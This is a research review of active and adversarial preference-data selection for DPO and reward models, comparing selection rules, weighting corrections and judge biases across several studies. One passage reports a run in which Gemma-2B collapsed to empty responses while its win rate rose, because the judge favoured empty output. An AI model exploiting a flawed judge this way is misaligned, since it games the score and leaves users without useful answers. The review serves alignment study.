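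Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with four that don't use the bounds. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. They also trained a separate reward model on each set of pairs.

In the table, the score gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the two responses, on a five-point scale. The DPO gain is the average improvement on four benchmarks covering maths, following instructions, truthfulness and chatbot quality. The reward model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Both gains are on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

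| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Score gap | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Best of four against one of the others | 4 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
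| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise any difference below 0.008 in the DPO column or 0.02 in the reward model column. By that standard, all three duelling-bandit rules did worse than random choice for DPO, and every rule with a gap above 1.5 did much better.

This is compatible with the p(1 − p) formula, which favours near-ties, because the formula covers only how precisely labels determine scores. DPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred response and avoid the rejected one, and two nearly perfect responses offer little contrast. Labels are also noisier for close pairs. The LLM judge's choices matched people's only 62.7% of the time on one benchmark, so many of its labels for near-ties were probably wrong.

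The results for reward models fit this explanation. InfoMax did worse than random choice for DPO on all four sets of prompts that Melikidze and colleagues tried. For reward models, it did better on three of them, though only by 0.019 to 0.031, and worse by 0.054 on the fourth. Uncertain pairs may therefore help a little in training a model to score responses, even when they work poorly for training one to write them.

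The rule that did best for DPO used no judgements. It paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed that the larger model's response was better. For prompts like these, a developer can improve a model without asking anyone what they prefer. The rule would be useless for a contested prompt, where there is no particular reason to think a larger model knows better what people want. The rule also produced by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the narrow source of its pairs.

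### What the label savings leave out

DPO performed better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 examples to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

The method saves labels but requires generating more responses. Choosing 10,000 pairs from 30 responses per prompt means generating 300,000 responses and judging 20,000 of them. Choosing 60,000 random pairs means generating and judging 120,000. The extra generation is worthwhile if people provide the labels, since an expert comparison costs far more than a few extra paragraphs from a model. It is less attractive when the judge is another language model.

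The selection rules also benefited from earlier training. Melikidze and colleagues put the reward heads on top of a frozen, existing reward model that they chose for its strong performance. This model could already distinguish good responses from bad ones fairly well, and the label budget doesn't include the data used to train it. A developer working on an unfamiliar kind of policy might not have such a model.

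Over five runs, the average DPO gain was 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, still more than twice the 0.046 from random pairs. The advantage was less reliable for reward models, where the averages were 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The best settings differed between DPO and reward models, so the repeated runs may not have used the best settings for reward models.

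The results also depended on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS led random choice by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, and the last figure is no larger than the usual variation between SimPO runs. When InfoMax was used with IPO, the trained model's maths score fell from 0.758 to 0.001.

### Active selection in online DPO

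Oh and colleagues tested a different arrangement called online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the responses. A judge labels some pairs of these responses, the model trains on the labels, and the updated model writes the next batch. Their active rule chooses both the prompts and the pairs to label.

The rule begins by keeping the prompts with the highest response entropy, estimated from M sampled responses:

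H(x) ≈ −(1/M) × Σ log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x. If the model answers "Paris" 90% of the time, each "Paris" adds about 0.1 to the sum, while an essay that the model is very unlikely to repeat word for word could add several hundred. The formula as written doesn't divide by length, so it gives high scores to prompts that call for long responses, as well as to prompts on which the model is uncertain.

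From the prompts that remain, the rule takes the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin:

margin = | β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] |

This is the score gap that DPO puts into the Bradley–Terry formula, with π₀ as the starting model and β as DPO's own constant. Under the trained model's implied scores, a margin of 0.1 gives one response a 52% chance of winning, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The rule keeps the pair with a margin of 3 and discards near-ties, although the overall method is called "uncertainty-based". The experiment therefore can't show whether labels for near-ties would have helped.

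Choosing such one-sided pairs relies on the trained model often being confidently wrong, because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. If the implied scores are accurate, a pair with a margin of 3 has an average weight of 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a tie. The rule also cannot rank pairs at first, because the trained model starts as a copy of π₀ and every margin is zero.

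### Random pairs did as well or better

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. Existing reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models provided the labels and judged how often each trained model beat its starting version. Standard benchmarks measured general ability. Each result is the average of three runs.

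These five examples show how much the results varied:

| Task and judge | Trained model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in ability, random | Change in ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
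| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

In the harmlessness tests, active selection had the higher win rate in six of the twelve combinations of judge and model. Random selection won all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 judge, across harmlessness and instruction following. When GPT-5 labelled the instruction-following pairs, the actively trained model beat its starting version 49% of the time, so by this measure it hadn't improved. Active selection was usually worse with the strongest judges, although Oh and colleagues describe the difference between the methods as negligible.

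One reported benefit of active selection is that it kept some fragile models from losing their general ability. With the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 points when trained on random pairs but gained 0.06 with active selection. The random runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. If two of the three runs had similar results, those two lost almost nothing and the third lost about 28 points. One collapse in three random runs, against none in three active runs, could easily be luck.

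The same pattern appeared for Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge, so luck is a less convincing explanation for the harmlessness results as a whole. But the pattern did not hold for instruction following, where random and active selection each had three combinations of judge and model with an average loss of more than nine points. Gemma-2B, for example, lost ability under both methods. Active selection may therefore protect a model in some settings, but not reliably.

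Win rates can hide these collapses. In one run with the Beaver judge, the average length of Gemma-2B's responses fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate had risen above 70%, because the judge rated empty responses above the starting model's. Selecting better pairs wouldn't fix a judge like this, because it mislabels whichever pair it is given.

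Active selection also took more time in these experiments, without consistently improving results. Each cycle of collecting labels and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, or about 20.2 times as long. The extra time would still be worthwhile if it saved many human labels. If a cycle produced 64 labels, it would add less than three seconds per label, while a careful comparison might take a person a minute or more.

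The amount of computation also depends on how a method measures uncertainty. In the UltraFeedback experiment, choosing pairs and updating the reward heads took 32 GPU hours, compared with 600 for generating the responses. Cercola and colleagues avoid an ensemble by estimating uncertainty only in the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters in their language model experiment. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) restricts the estimate to a few directions in which the model's parameters can vary, and reports shorter running times on simulated control tasks.

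### Why the two papers differ

The candidate responses probably account for much of the difference. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own responses are already informative enough for random choice to work well, but they didn't vary the source of the responses. Melikidze and colleagues varied it by rerunning DRTS with fewer models.

| Models writing the responses | DPO gain |
|---|---|
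| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

Most of the gain disappeared when only the largest models were used. DRTS needs poor responses to contrast with good ones, and a model that samples from itself may not produce them. This suggests that choosing pairs carefully may add little in online DPO because the responses are too similar in quality, however informative they are. This explanation is more specific than the one Oh and colleagues give.

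Both papers tested rules that prefer large gaps, but they measured the gaps differently. DRTS and DeltaUCB used heads built on a strong reward model, which could give bad responses low scores before the model being trained had learned anything. The rule in online DPO used the implied scores of the model being trained, which reflected only what it had learned so far. That rule also dropped prompts, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback labelled one pair for every prompt it processed. A model trained only on high-entropy prompts might do worse on ordinary ones, which would lower its win rate over all prompts.

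The papers also define success differently. Much of the gain in the UltraFeedback experiment came from AlpacaEval 2, the chatbot benchmark, where DRTS improved the score by 0.259. Without it, the average gain falls to 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random pairs, so DRTS still leads but by less. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference between the papers' results, since the models have similar sizes, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Neither paper tested a model as large as those leading developers deploy, and active selection could be more or less useful at that scale.

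Neither group ran the other's selection rule on its own responses. Running DeltaUCB in online DPO would show whether the rule or the source of the responses matters more.

### What the theory guarantees

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a mathematical argument for asking about near-ties. Their goal is to identify the preferred response in every pair from a fixed collection, with as few labels as possible. Suppose a developer has estimates for two pairs:

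| Pair | Estimated score gap | Range that the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.6 |

Pair 1 has the wider range, so a rule that only reduces uncertainty would ask about it. DeltaUCB would choose it too, because its gap could be as large as 3.5. But every value in the range is positive, so the developer already knows which response wins. The simpler of the two methods that Zhao and Jun propose therefore ranks pairs by

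remaining uncertainty = half the width of the range − |estimated gap|

This gives 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 for pair 1 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for pair 2, so the next question is about pair 2.

The rule above can need far fewer labels than a method that reduces uncertainty evenly. If one of d unrelated pairs has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1, the number of labels grows as d/ε² for the even method, while the rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, before multiplying by constants and logarithmic factors.

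For their other method, Zhao and Jun prove that, with a probability the developer chooses in advance, it will stop after a limited number of labels and order every pair correctly. The main term in that limit depends on

ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of (uncertainty)² / (true gap)²

where an allocation is a way of dividing the labels among the pairs. They also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do much better on this term. The possible shortfall depends on how one-sided the clearest pair is. The factor is about 1.2 if raters split 88–12 on that pair and about 19 if they split 99.3–0.7.

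The proof assumes that each response's true score is a weighted sum of known features, that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that no pair is an exact tie. The method also needs a limit on how one-sided a pair can be. Raters label every selected pair again at the end, because the final step is valid only for labels that did not influence the selection.

These assumptions are least realistic for contested cases. When raters are evenly divided, the gap is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. When the gap is 0.01, which corresponds to a 50.25–49.75 split, establishing the preference takes about 10,000 times as many labels as when the gap is 1. Most developers would rather record that people are divided than pay for enough labels to find out which side is slightly ahead.

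The guarantee also covers only the ordering of pairs. Zhao and Jun do not address how a better reward model affects the language model trained with it. Since large gaps worked best for DPO in the UltraFeedback experiment, a developer might reasonably use near-ties to train a reward model and clear contrasts to train a language model directly.

### Human labels and behaviour at the boundary

Neither Melikidze and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues used human labels. Zhao and Jun did, but they replayed stored choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data instead of recruiting raters. Over 50 runs, their simpler rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random choice. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses to new prompts, two larger reward models also tended to favour the picks of those trained with this rule, though some differences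 were small enough to be chance. Cercola and colleagues also used an existing dataset of human preferences, with a model of only 70 million parameters.

An experiment on stored labels can't measure how people react to being asked mostly hard questions. Each pair in the Anthropic data has one fixed label, so the experiment couldn't collect several people's judgments of a near-tie. A rater might also have answered differently after judging fifty near-ties in a row. Tung and colleagues did ask people actively chosen questions, but only about robot routes.

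None of these language model experiments reports separately how a trained model behaves near the boundary of a policy. The closest measure is the part of RewardBench 2 that covers ties between similar answers. Melikidze and colleagues found that scores on this part varied more between runs than scores on any other part of the benchmark, but they did not report them for each selection rule.

An average win rate would probably miss an improvement on boundary cases. Suppose they make up 2% of the test prompts, and choosing pairs near the boundary raises the win rate on them from 50% to 80%. The overall win rate would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs in most of Oh and colleagues' results. To detect the improvement, a developer would need a separate test set of boundary cases, with several human judgements for each, and would have to report those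 results alongside the results for ordinary prompts.

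## A randomised comparison of adversarial and ordinary data collection

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) is the best controlled test of hard cases written by people. Question writers were randomly assigned either to try to make a model fail or to write ordinary questions. Each question has a correct answer in a short passage, so the study doesn't measure preferences. The result is also easier to interpret, because disputes about the right behaviour can't explain much of the difference between the trained models.

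### Who wrote the questions

Kaushik and colleagues assigned workers at random to three groups. Workers in every group read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about the passage and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool a language model called BERT, another tried to fool one called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages and earned 75 cents for each set of five questions. Workers in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for every question that fooled the model, so their pay doubled if all five did.

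Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. To build matched training sets, the researchers took every passage on which BERT had failed at least once and counted the failures. If BERT had failed on two of the five questions, they put those two in one training set, two random questions by the same adversarial group in another, and two ordinary questions in a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions, covering the same passages with the same number of questions per passage. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, then trained each of three language models ten times on every set.

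### Better against attacks, worse elsewhere

The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a model that neither adversarial group had attacked. Exact match is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to the reference answer. The three adversarial test sets come from earlier work in which people tried to fool RoBERTa, BERT and an older model called BiDAF. The last column is a simple average of the scores on 12 other datasets.

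| Training data | Attacks on RoBERTa | Attacks on BERT | Attacks on BiDAF | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| Random adversarial attempts | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Original data only | 15.7 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| Original + ordinary questions | 16.1 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 47.7 |
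| Original + questions that fooled BERT | 25.2 | 35.9 | 49.6 | 42.2 |
| Original + random adversarial attempts | 24.6 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its exact-match score by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points on the three adversarial test sets. When each kind of question was mixed with the original data, the gains were 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points. Kaushik and colleagues quote the second set of figures in their text without mentioning the mixing, but the figures match only the mixed runs in their results.

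On the 12 other datasets, which include news, trivia and biomedical questions, models trained on adversarial questions usually scored lower than models trained on ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored lower on every dataset except DROP, which is itself adversarial, and its average across all 12 was 5.9 points lower. BERT scored significantly lower on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six of those nine. A developer who tested only on adversarial questions would have concluded that adversarial data was clearly better.

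### Mixing in the original data

Developers rarely train on adversarial cases alone, so the mixed runs are closer to normal practice. The original data consisted of 23,100 questions from an existing dataset, so the new questions made up about a third of the mixture.

Mixing the questions that fooled BERT with the original data mostly preserved RoBERTa's performance on questions like the original ones. Its exact match on a test set from the same source was 41.4 after training only on questions that fooled BERT, 72.6 after training on the mixture and 73.5 after training only on the original data. On the 12 other datasets, however, its average was 42.2 with the mixture and 46.6 with the original data alone. Adding 11,300 questions that fooled BERT was therefore worse than adding nothing, but a test on the original kind of question would have shown a drop of only 0.9 points.

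This makes the results from Redwood's injury classifier less reassuring, because Redwood checked for extra false alarms on stories from the same source as the classifier's ordinary training data. RoBERTa also lost very little on questions from its original source.

Mixing had a different effect on ELECTRA. When trained only on random attempts to fool BERT, it scored about three points higher against attacks on RoBERTa than when trained on ordinary questions. With the original data included, this difference was no longer statistically significant.

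### What happens when a developer keeps only the failures

The random adversarial attempts were the best compromise for RoBERTa. Mixed with the original data, they brought almost all the improvement against attacks and left the average on the other datasets at 47.0, just below the 47.7 for ordinary questions. The same workers wrote these attempts and the questions that fooled BERT, with the same bonus. The main difference was that the random attempts didn't have to fool BERT to be included.

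The explanation may partly be that keeping only successful attempts removes certain kinds of question. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and 50 of the successful ones. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, which gave workers a reason to ask about something else. The filter then removed many of the date questions they did write. A model trained on the remaining questions has few examples of a common and fairly easy kind.

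For contested cases, keeping only the failures also changes the mix of labels. Suppose the filter on the neighbourhood message board lets through 100 posts about children who have started babysitting, and raters call 50 of them adverts. If the developer keeps only the posts the filter got wrong, the training set will contain just those 50, all labelled "advert", even though the raters were evenly split and none of them made a mistake. Selecting posts by the filter's prediction, without looking at the labels, would have kept all 100.

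Labelling errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and the model's answer differs from the reference on 90% of those questions and 20% of the rest. Then 19% of the apparent failures will have wrong reference answers.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar problem in test data. They used a program to repeatedly remove examples that simple classifiers could predict from one model's internal representations, then tested 18 models on the remaining examples. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also depended on which model was used for filtering. Annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples,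 so a developer who compares two trained models on only the hardest of these may be relying on the least reliable labels.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

The workers in the randomised study attacked models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that adversarial data helps only over many rounds, when the model is updated between rounds as Sparrow was. They used the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a passage. One group of workers wrote sentences without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds, all about the same ten passages.

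The final test used about 1,000 sentences that researchers had written about those passages without trying to fool a particular model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The best adversarially trained model was right 84.4% of the time, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. People were right 93.2% of the time.

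The adversarial sentences were longer and more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without the passage. A model that saw only the sentence guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sentences. The adversarial sentences cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues argue that they were still better value because the improvement from ordinary data soon levelled off.

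The advantage didn't extend to unfamiliar material. On two existing test sets with other passages, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds of attacks hadn't reduced performance there, whereas a single round had done so in the question-answering study.

The difference in coverage may explain much of the contrast between the studies. Wallace and colleagues collected roughly 700 training sentences about each passage and tested the model on the same passages, so the attacks had a good chance of covering the test material. The training sets built from attacks on BERT had only about three questions per passage. A chatbot has to handle a far wider range of situations than ten passages can cover, so a developer might need many more than 20 rounds to get similar coverage.

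The long experiment also provides little evidence about contested cases. Other workers checked every sentence, and the researchers kept a sentence only if all three checkers, or at least four out of five, agreed on its label. The results therefore support repeated searches for clear failures, but not necessarily for questions that divide people.

### When the mix does no lasting harm

A training set full of hard cases doesn't have to mislead a model. Suppose the label depends only on the case, so a babysitting post gets the same share of "advert" votes however the developer came to ask about it, and the model is flexible enough to reproduce the right share for every kind of post. With enough labels of each kind, it will learn each share from posts of that kind. The mix of posts then affects how quickly the model learns, but not what it eventually learns. With few labels the mix still matters,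 which may be why ordinary data led in the first four rounds.

The label no longer depends only on the case if raters' standards shift with the mix of cases, as they did in the blue-dot experiments, or if the developer keeps only the failures. If the model isn't flexible enough to fit every kind of case, the mix also determines which errors remain.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how this can happen in DPO. They prove that DPO fits the scores that best match people's preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the trained model can represent people's true scores exactly, these frequencies don't affect the result. Otherwise, the frequencies can change which response the model favours.

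In their example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best. The model has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely. The table shows the scores that DPO would learn from unlimited, error-free data at two frequencies, with C's score set to zero.

| How often people compare A with C | A | B | C | Favoured response |
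|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as each other pair | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | B |
| Ten times as often as each other pair | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | A |

People's preferences are the same in both rows. In the second row, the many comparisons between A and C raise A's score, which lowers B's, and the model ranks the second-best response first. The switch happens once people compare A with C about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

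Such a crude trade-off would be rare in a real language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers. But there are far more possible prompts and responses than that, so Gopalan and colleagues expect some mismatch in practice. They propose a modified version of DPO that gives the scores extra freedom during training, and report that it matched held-out human preferences better than standard DPO.

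### Correcting for the mix

Even if the trained model learns the right behaviour, a developer can misread the labels by assuming they occur as often in deployment as in the sample. Suppose boundary cases make up 5% of deployment but half of a sample of 1,000 labels, and people want the system to refuse in 60% of boundary cases and 2% of ordinary ones. People then want a refusal in 300 boundary cases and 10 ordinary ones, or 31% of the sample.

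To estimate the rate in deployment, the developer gives each label an importance weight, which is the share of that kind of case in deployment divided by its share in the sample.

| Kind of case | Share of deployment | Share of labels | Weight | Refusals wanted | Weighted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 300 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 10 | 19 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 310 | 49 |

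The weighted rate is 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%, so the raw figure was more than six times too high.

Weighting has a cost because the ordinary labels now carry most of the estimate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (500 × 0.1² + 500 × 1.9²) ≈ 552

The 1,000 weighted labels are therefore about as informative as 552 random ones for a quantity that varies equally in both groups. But refusals vary much more among boundary cases, which the sample has many of, so the standard error of the 4.9% estimate is 0.60 percentage points, slightly better than the 0.68 points from 1,000 random labels. The sample is much better for studying the boundary itself, where it estimates the 60% figure with a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 6.9 for a random sample, which would include only about 50 boundary cases.

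These calculations assume the developer knows how common boundary cases are. If boundary cases make up 10% of deployment instead of 5%, the correct refusal rate is 7.8%. To estimate their share, the developer needs a random sample of real traffic and a consistent way to sort it into boundary and ordinary cases.

The boundary cases in the sample also have to resemble those in deployment. That is plausible if the developer draws them at random from the boundary cases in real traffic. It is much less plausible if a paid adversary or a language model invented them, because nobody can calculate how likely an invented case was to enter the sample. Weighting the whole group by 0.1 would correct its share of the sample, but the cases in it could still differ from those in deployment.

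*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) studies selection from a fixed pool, where the developer does know the selection probabilities. The paper shows that weighting can remove the bias completely only if every unlabelled case has some chance of selection. An active learning method that always picks the highest-ranked case fails this condition unless the developer also picks some cases at random.

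Ordinary importance weights also need an adjustment, because active learning normally removes each labelled case from the pool. For the label collected at step m, Farquhar and colleagues use

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ]

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels and q is the probability of choosing that case at that step. If every remaining case is equally likely, the weight is 1. If the first of 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 had five times the average chance of selection, its weight is 0.28. The weights move towards 1 as the developer labels more of the pool, because there are fewer missing cases to correct for.

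### Weighting can make training worse

A correction that improves an estimate doesn't always improve a trained model. Farquhar and colleagues first fitted a straight line to data that didn't follow one. Active learning had chosen too many unusual points, which pulled the line away from the rest of the data. Weighting the points brought the line close to the one that the whole pool would have given.

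For small neural networks that classified images, weighting removed the statistical bias but left performance on new images about the same or slightly worse. Flexible models tend to overfit, which makes their errors on the training data too low. Active learning selects difficult examples, which makes the measured errors too high. These two biases partly cancelled out, and weighting corrected only the one from active learning, leaving the effect of overfitting without that offset. Farquhar and colleagues' strongest recommendation is therefore to use weighting when evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the training data is no longer a concern.

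For preference elicitation, this suggests using weights whenever a developer reports how often people want a behaviour or how often a model gets it wrong. Whether to use them in training needs to be tested for each model. Language models are flexible, like the image networks, but the networks in these experiments had only about 80,000 parameters, so the result may not apply to language models.

### Recent tests on preference data

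Recent work on preference data has tested parts of this argument without repeating the randomised design. Zhou and Biyik compared active and random queries under five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Active queries clearly outperformed random ones with three of these methods but not with the other two, one of which the paper proposes. The benefit of active queries may therefore depend on how well the learner estimates its uncertainty.

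Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied importance weights to a different mismatch. Raters usually compare responses from the starting model, but reinforcement learning changes the responses, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike anything the raters saw. The proposed method retrains the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write:

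weight = [π(w) × π(l)] / [π₀(w) × π₀(l)]

The symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, the method did better than standard reinforcement learning and DPO, without new labels. This suggests that weighting can help in preference training, although nobody had selected the pairs for being hard.

The weights can become extreme. If the current model is 100 times more likely than the starting model to write each response in a pair, the pair gets a weight of 10,000 and can outweigh the rest of the data. Ackermann and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. In the refusal example, taking square roots would raise the effective sample size from 552 to 718, but also move the estimated refusal rate from 4.9% to 12.8%. That bias may be acceptable in training if it makes the result more stable,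 but not in a report on what people want.

If an LLM judge supplies some of the labels, choosing hard cases can also expose errors that an earlier check missed. Suppose a judge favours the longer response 10 percentage points too often on factual prompts and 10 points too rarely on requests for advice. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and the judge appears to have no length bias. If active learning then selects a sample in which 80% of the prompts are factual, the judge will favour longer responses 6 points too often overall, and the reward model will learn the same bias.

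Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, account for this problem when choosing pairs. Their method uses earlier human and judge labels to model how the judge differs from people, then avoids relying on pairs where a judge's quirk and a real human preference would produce the same label. The researchers tested it with 17 judges and 15 label budgets on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses. Their measure of how far the learned scores would lead a model away from people's preferences was 29.1% lower than with a matched method that ignored the judge's quirks when choosing pairs. The advantage depends on modelling those quirks well, and Du and colleagues show that errors in modelling them can make their method the worse choice.

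## When difficult preference pairs make a model worse: Selective DPO

Training on questions that had fooled BERT made question-answering models worse on most other questions. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found a similar problem in preference data that had not been selected for difficulty. Models trained with DPO did better when they left out the most difficult pairs, a method they call Selective DPO. They argue that these pairs exceed the model's capacity, so a larger model could learn from them. If that is right, a developer who collects boundary cases may be paying for data that a small model can't use.

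### How Gao and colleagues measure difficulty

Their most direct measure of difficulty is the learned step, the point in training after which the model's DPO-implied score for the preferred response is always more than 0.4 above its score for the rejected one. They measured it on 300 held-out pairs for four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model ten times on different samples of the data, and it learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

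Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which is too slow for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore rank pairs by validation loss. They split the data in half, train a reference model on each half, and calculate each pair's DPO loss under the model that wasn't trained on it. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three losses. For all four models, the correlation between this average and the average learned step was above 0.92.

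The loss is −log σ(g), where g is the reference model's score for the response labelled as preferred minus its score for the other. The gaps in this table are invented:

| Pair | g | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and correctly labelled | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| Near-tie | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear but mislabelled | −2.2 | 2.31 |
| Correctly labelled exception to a general pattern | −2.2 | 2.31 |

Near-ties get a moderate loss, and the highest losses go to pairs whose labels contradict what the reference model learned from the other half of the data. Suppose a chatbot should give specific legal answers except when children's data are involved, and only 2% of the pairs involve children's data. A reference model trained mostly on pairs where the specific answer wins may predict that it wins in these pairs too. These pairs then get a high loss even though their labels are correct.

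The stable learning order doesn't show which explanation is right. A mislabelled pair would also be learned late in every run, because it has the same wrong label each time.

### What the hard pairs did to performance

Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

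On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs cut the win rate by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

Selective DPO keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and presents it from easy to hard. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9 to 16 percentage points higher than standard DPO's. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Part of this gain came from longer responses, which judges tend to favour. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues took the results for standard DPO from an earlier paper but tuned Selective DPO themselves, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

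### Were the hard pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations on Mistral-7B and the Argilla data. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, in case those labels were wrong. They mixed random pairs into every batch, in case a sudden move to hard pairs made the model forget what it had learned. They also tried higher and lower learning rates. Performance still declined with each of these changes.

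Flipping every label is a weak test for labeling errors. The hardest 40% of 7,000 pairs is 2,800 pairs. If 30% of those had wrong labels, flipping all 2,800 would correct 840 labels and make 1,960 correct ones wrong. The test could show an improvement only if most of the labels were wrong.

A more selective version flipped a label only when a reward model disagreed with it. On UltraFeedback, this raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. These small gains are better evidence against simple labelling mistakes as the explanation, although this depends on the reward model being right.

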